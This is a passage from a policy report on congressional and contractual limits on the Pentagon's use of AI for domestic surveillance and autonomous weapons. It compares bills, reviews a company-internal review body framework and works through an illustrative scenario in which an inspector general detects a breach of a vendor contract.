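The HALO Act appears stricter. It forbids using AI to infer the past location of anyone in the United States from purchased data, unless a judge has authorized it for that person or the law otherwise requires it. It covers uses with the "intent, purpose, or outcome" of such tracking, so the Pentagon could not avoid the ban by calling the results incidental, as it might under OpenAI's word "intentionally". But a list of exceptions near the end excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems" from the section containing these bans. A government lawyer could argue that a program for analyzing location data is such a system. If the argument succeeded, the exception would remove much of the protection against surveillance.

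Liang reports that the committee's draft largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and has less specific protections against domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals. The mosque search might well remain legal under the draft.

On weapons, the committee kept the Pentagon's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but added requirements, including human supervision, a way to stop the system and records of how it selects targets. Liang also reports that President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June to rewrite Directive 3000.09. A statute would limit what the new directive could permit, but a contract that refers to department policy might not. Gillibrand would go further and ban autonomous weapons outside a few categories, such as the defense of bases against incoming missiles. The Pentagon could field any other autonomous weapon only if Congress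 passed a resolution naming it, and the permission would expire after three years.

Statutory limits apply whichever company the Pentagon chooses, and they give inspectors general and courts a standard they already know how to apply, but someone still has to detect a breach. Under both bills, the secretary certifies or attests that the department complies, and neither bill expressly lets a vendor or a person under surveillance sue. The HALO Act would require the secretary to "immediately cease all use" of an existing weapon system that he could not attest was compliant. The same provision also calls for any justification for continuing to use the system, so it is unclear whether he would have to give up one he wanted to keep.

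### A review body inside the company

The Alignment Forum framework would have a company review its own government contracts through a seven-member body. The body would apply two standards, one requiring human control over each decision to use force and the other forbidding the use of AI to profile people who are not already specific subjects of investigation. Four members would come from AI research, two from the teams that sell to or serve the public sector, and one from outside AI research and engineering, such as a lawyer. Contracts that might conflict with a standard would normally wait up to ten business days for a review, which could be extended by ten more.

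The body could not block a contract. If it found one non-compliant, the chief scientist or chief executive could go ahead after explaining why in writing. The company would tell its AI employees each year how often this had happened. Employees could ask whether their own project complied and decline to keep working on it if executives had overruled a finding against it. Before dissolving the body, the company would have to give those employees 30 days' notice and disclose any unresolved findings.

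The surveillance standard is more precise than anything OpenAI or Anthropic has published. It covers purchased data and treats a list of identifiable people as individual profiling, so the Pentagon could not defend the mosque search by saying it ran only once. A judge would have to approve individual analysis of people in the United States, including analysis of data the government collected about them by accident.

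To enforce the standards, the company would have to monitor sensitive uses and be able to suspend service within 72 hours of having reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. It would therefore offer models for those uses only in its own cloud or on customer hardware with a permanent connection. On isolated networks, it would supply only models for narrow tasks such as translation, after trying to remove their more dangerous abilities. These terms would have ruled out Anthropic's arrangement for Claude on classified networks. They would also give the company much of the control that the Pentagon fears. If a shutdown might endanger people, however, the company could restrict one capability instead of suspending all service.

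The Pentagon would probably refuse, because the framework rejects "any lawful use" as a standard and requires the legal memoranda behind intended uses, while Hegseth has ordered the opposite. Its author expected resistance and included less important provisions to give up in negotiations, such as the body's right to take concerns to the company's board.

The body's independence from the company is limited too. The chief scientist appoints its members and can remove them with a written explanation. A company lawyer attends its deliberations so that the company can claim attorney-client privilege over the findings, and the public might never see them. The design is therefore better at showing employees when executives abandon a policy than at proving to outsiders that the government has kept a contract. It could still complement an outside check, because someone in the company has to decide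 when to refer a suspected breach. The framework lets the company retire a standard if Congress passes protections at least as strong and five of the seven members agree.

### What Congress had done by December 2026

Earlier legislation mostly concerns how the government evaluates AI. The defense act for fiscal year 2026 requires a standard assessment framework for the Pentagon's AI models and a committee of senior officials on advanced AI, according to LawAI. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* describes a team the act creates to set mandatory assessment and oversight requirements. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* discusses a provision that comes closer to checking use. It requires intelligence agencies to track the "lawfulness" of AI they buy, but not whether they follow a vendor's stricter terms.

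The Gillibrand and Schiff bills went to the Senate Armed Services Committee in June 2026. The committee based its own draft mainly on the Coons-Reed bill and also used parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Kelly wanted to ensure people keep authority over lethal force. The House Armed Services Committee's version was shorter and deferred more to the Pentagon. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) on 23 June sought a review of the Pentagon's use of advanced AI, including systems that recommend targets without meaningful human control.

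The House passed its bill on 22 July. In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to put strong limits in the final version. On 8 December the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text, which was not yet law. Their announcement does not mention AI, so the June draft is evidence of what the committee wanted but not of what Congress will enact. The House copy of the negotiated bill, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), does have a section on the availability of the weapons testing office's annual reports, which the Pentagon had closed to the public.

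### One suspected breach under a combined design

In the most promising combination, the agency keeps the records, the inspector general must sample them, and the vendor can refer suspicious patterns without reading any prompts. This combination and the numbers below are original to this report and are only illustrative. Suppose the vendor hosts the model, its contract forbids mass surveillance of Americans, and Congress has required the inspector general to take part.

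In the week of 1 March 2027, an analyst runs the mosque search and 39 similar ones. A classifier flags all 40. The agency's reviewers receive the prompts, while the vendor receives only the category, the time and a project code. The model still answers, because blocking every flagged request would also stop legitimate ones, about 1,000 a day in the earlier example. The design fails at the flagging step if the analyst words the searches to look harmless or uses a system the vendor does not host.

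**Review.** By 8 March, a reviewer in the agency has closed all 40 flags as lawful intelligence work. The reviewer works for the department and may have applied the law instead of the contract. The inspector general therefore rereads a random one in 20 of all closed flags, about 50 a day, which takes one person roughly four hours. The chance that the sample includes at least one of the analyst's searches is:

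1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = about 87%

If the analyst had run only one search, the chance would be 5%. The vendor might also notice 40 flags from one project and refer the project. A single search of an enormous database could do as much harm as the other 39 combined, but neither check is likely to catch it.

**Finding.** The inspector general's office compares the log with the vendor's hashes, interviews the analyst and reads the contract. In early May, it concludes that the searches broke the restriction. It sends the armed services committees a classified report and tells the vendor only that one project is in breach. Two months would be fast compared with the Signal and Maven reviews, and the secretary could halt the review on security grounds. The Pentagon could also dispute the meaning of "surveillance" in the contract, and the vendor might then need a ruling from a contract appeals board.

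**Consequence.** The contract gives the agency ten days to stop. If it refuses, the vendor may suspend only that project's account, unless a named senior official certifies that lives depend on it and informs Congress. The searches would end by mid-May, several months before even the fastest contract claim would produce a ruling. The analyst's list would still exist, so the contract should also require the agency to delete it.

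The Pentagon could comply with all of this and move the project to another company's model on the same day. The second company's terms might allow the search, and the first company would have no right to know about it. A statutory limit would forbid the search on either model, but the inspector general would still need the second model's records to detect the search.
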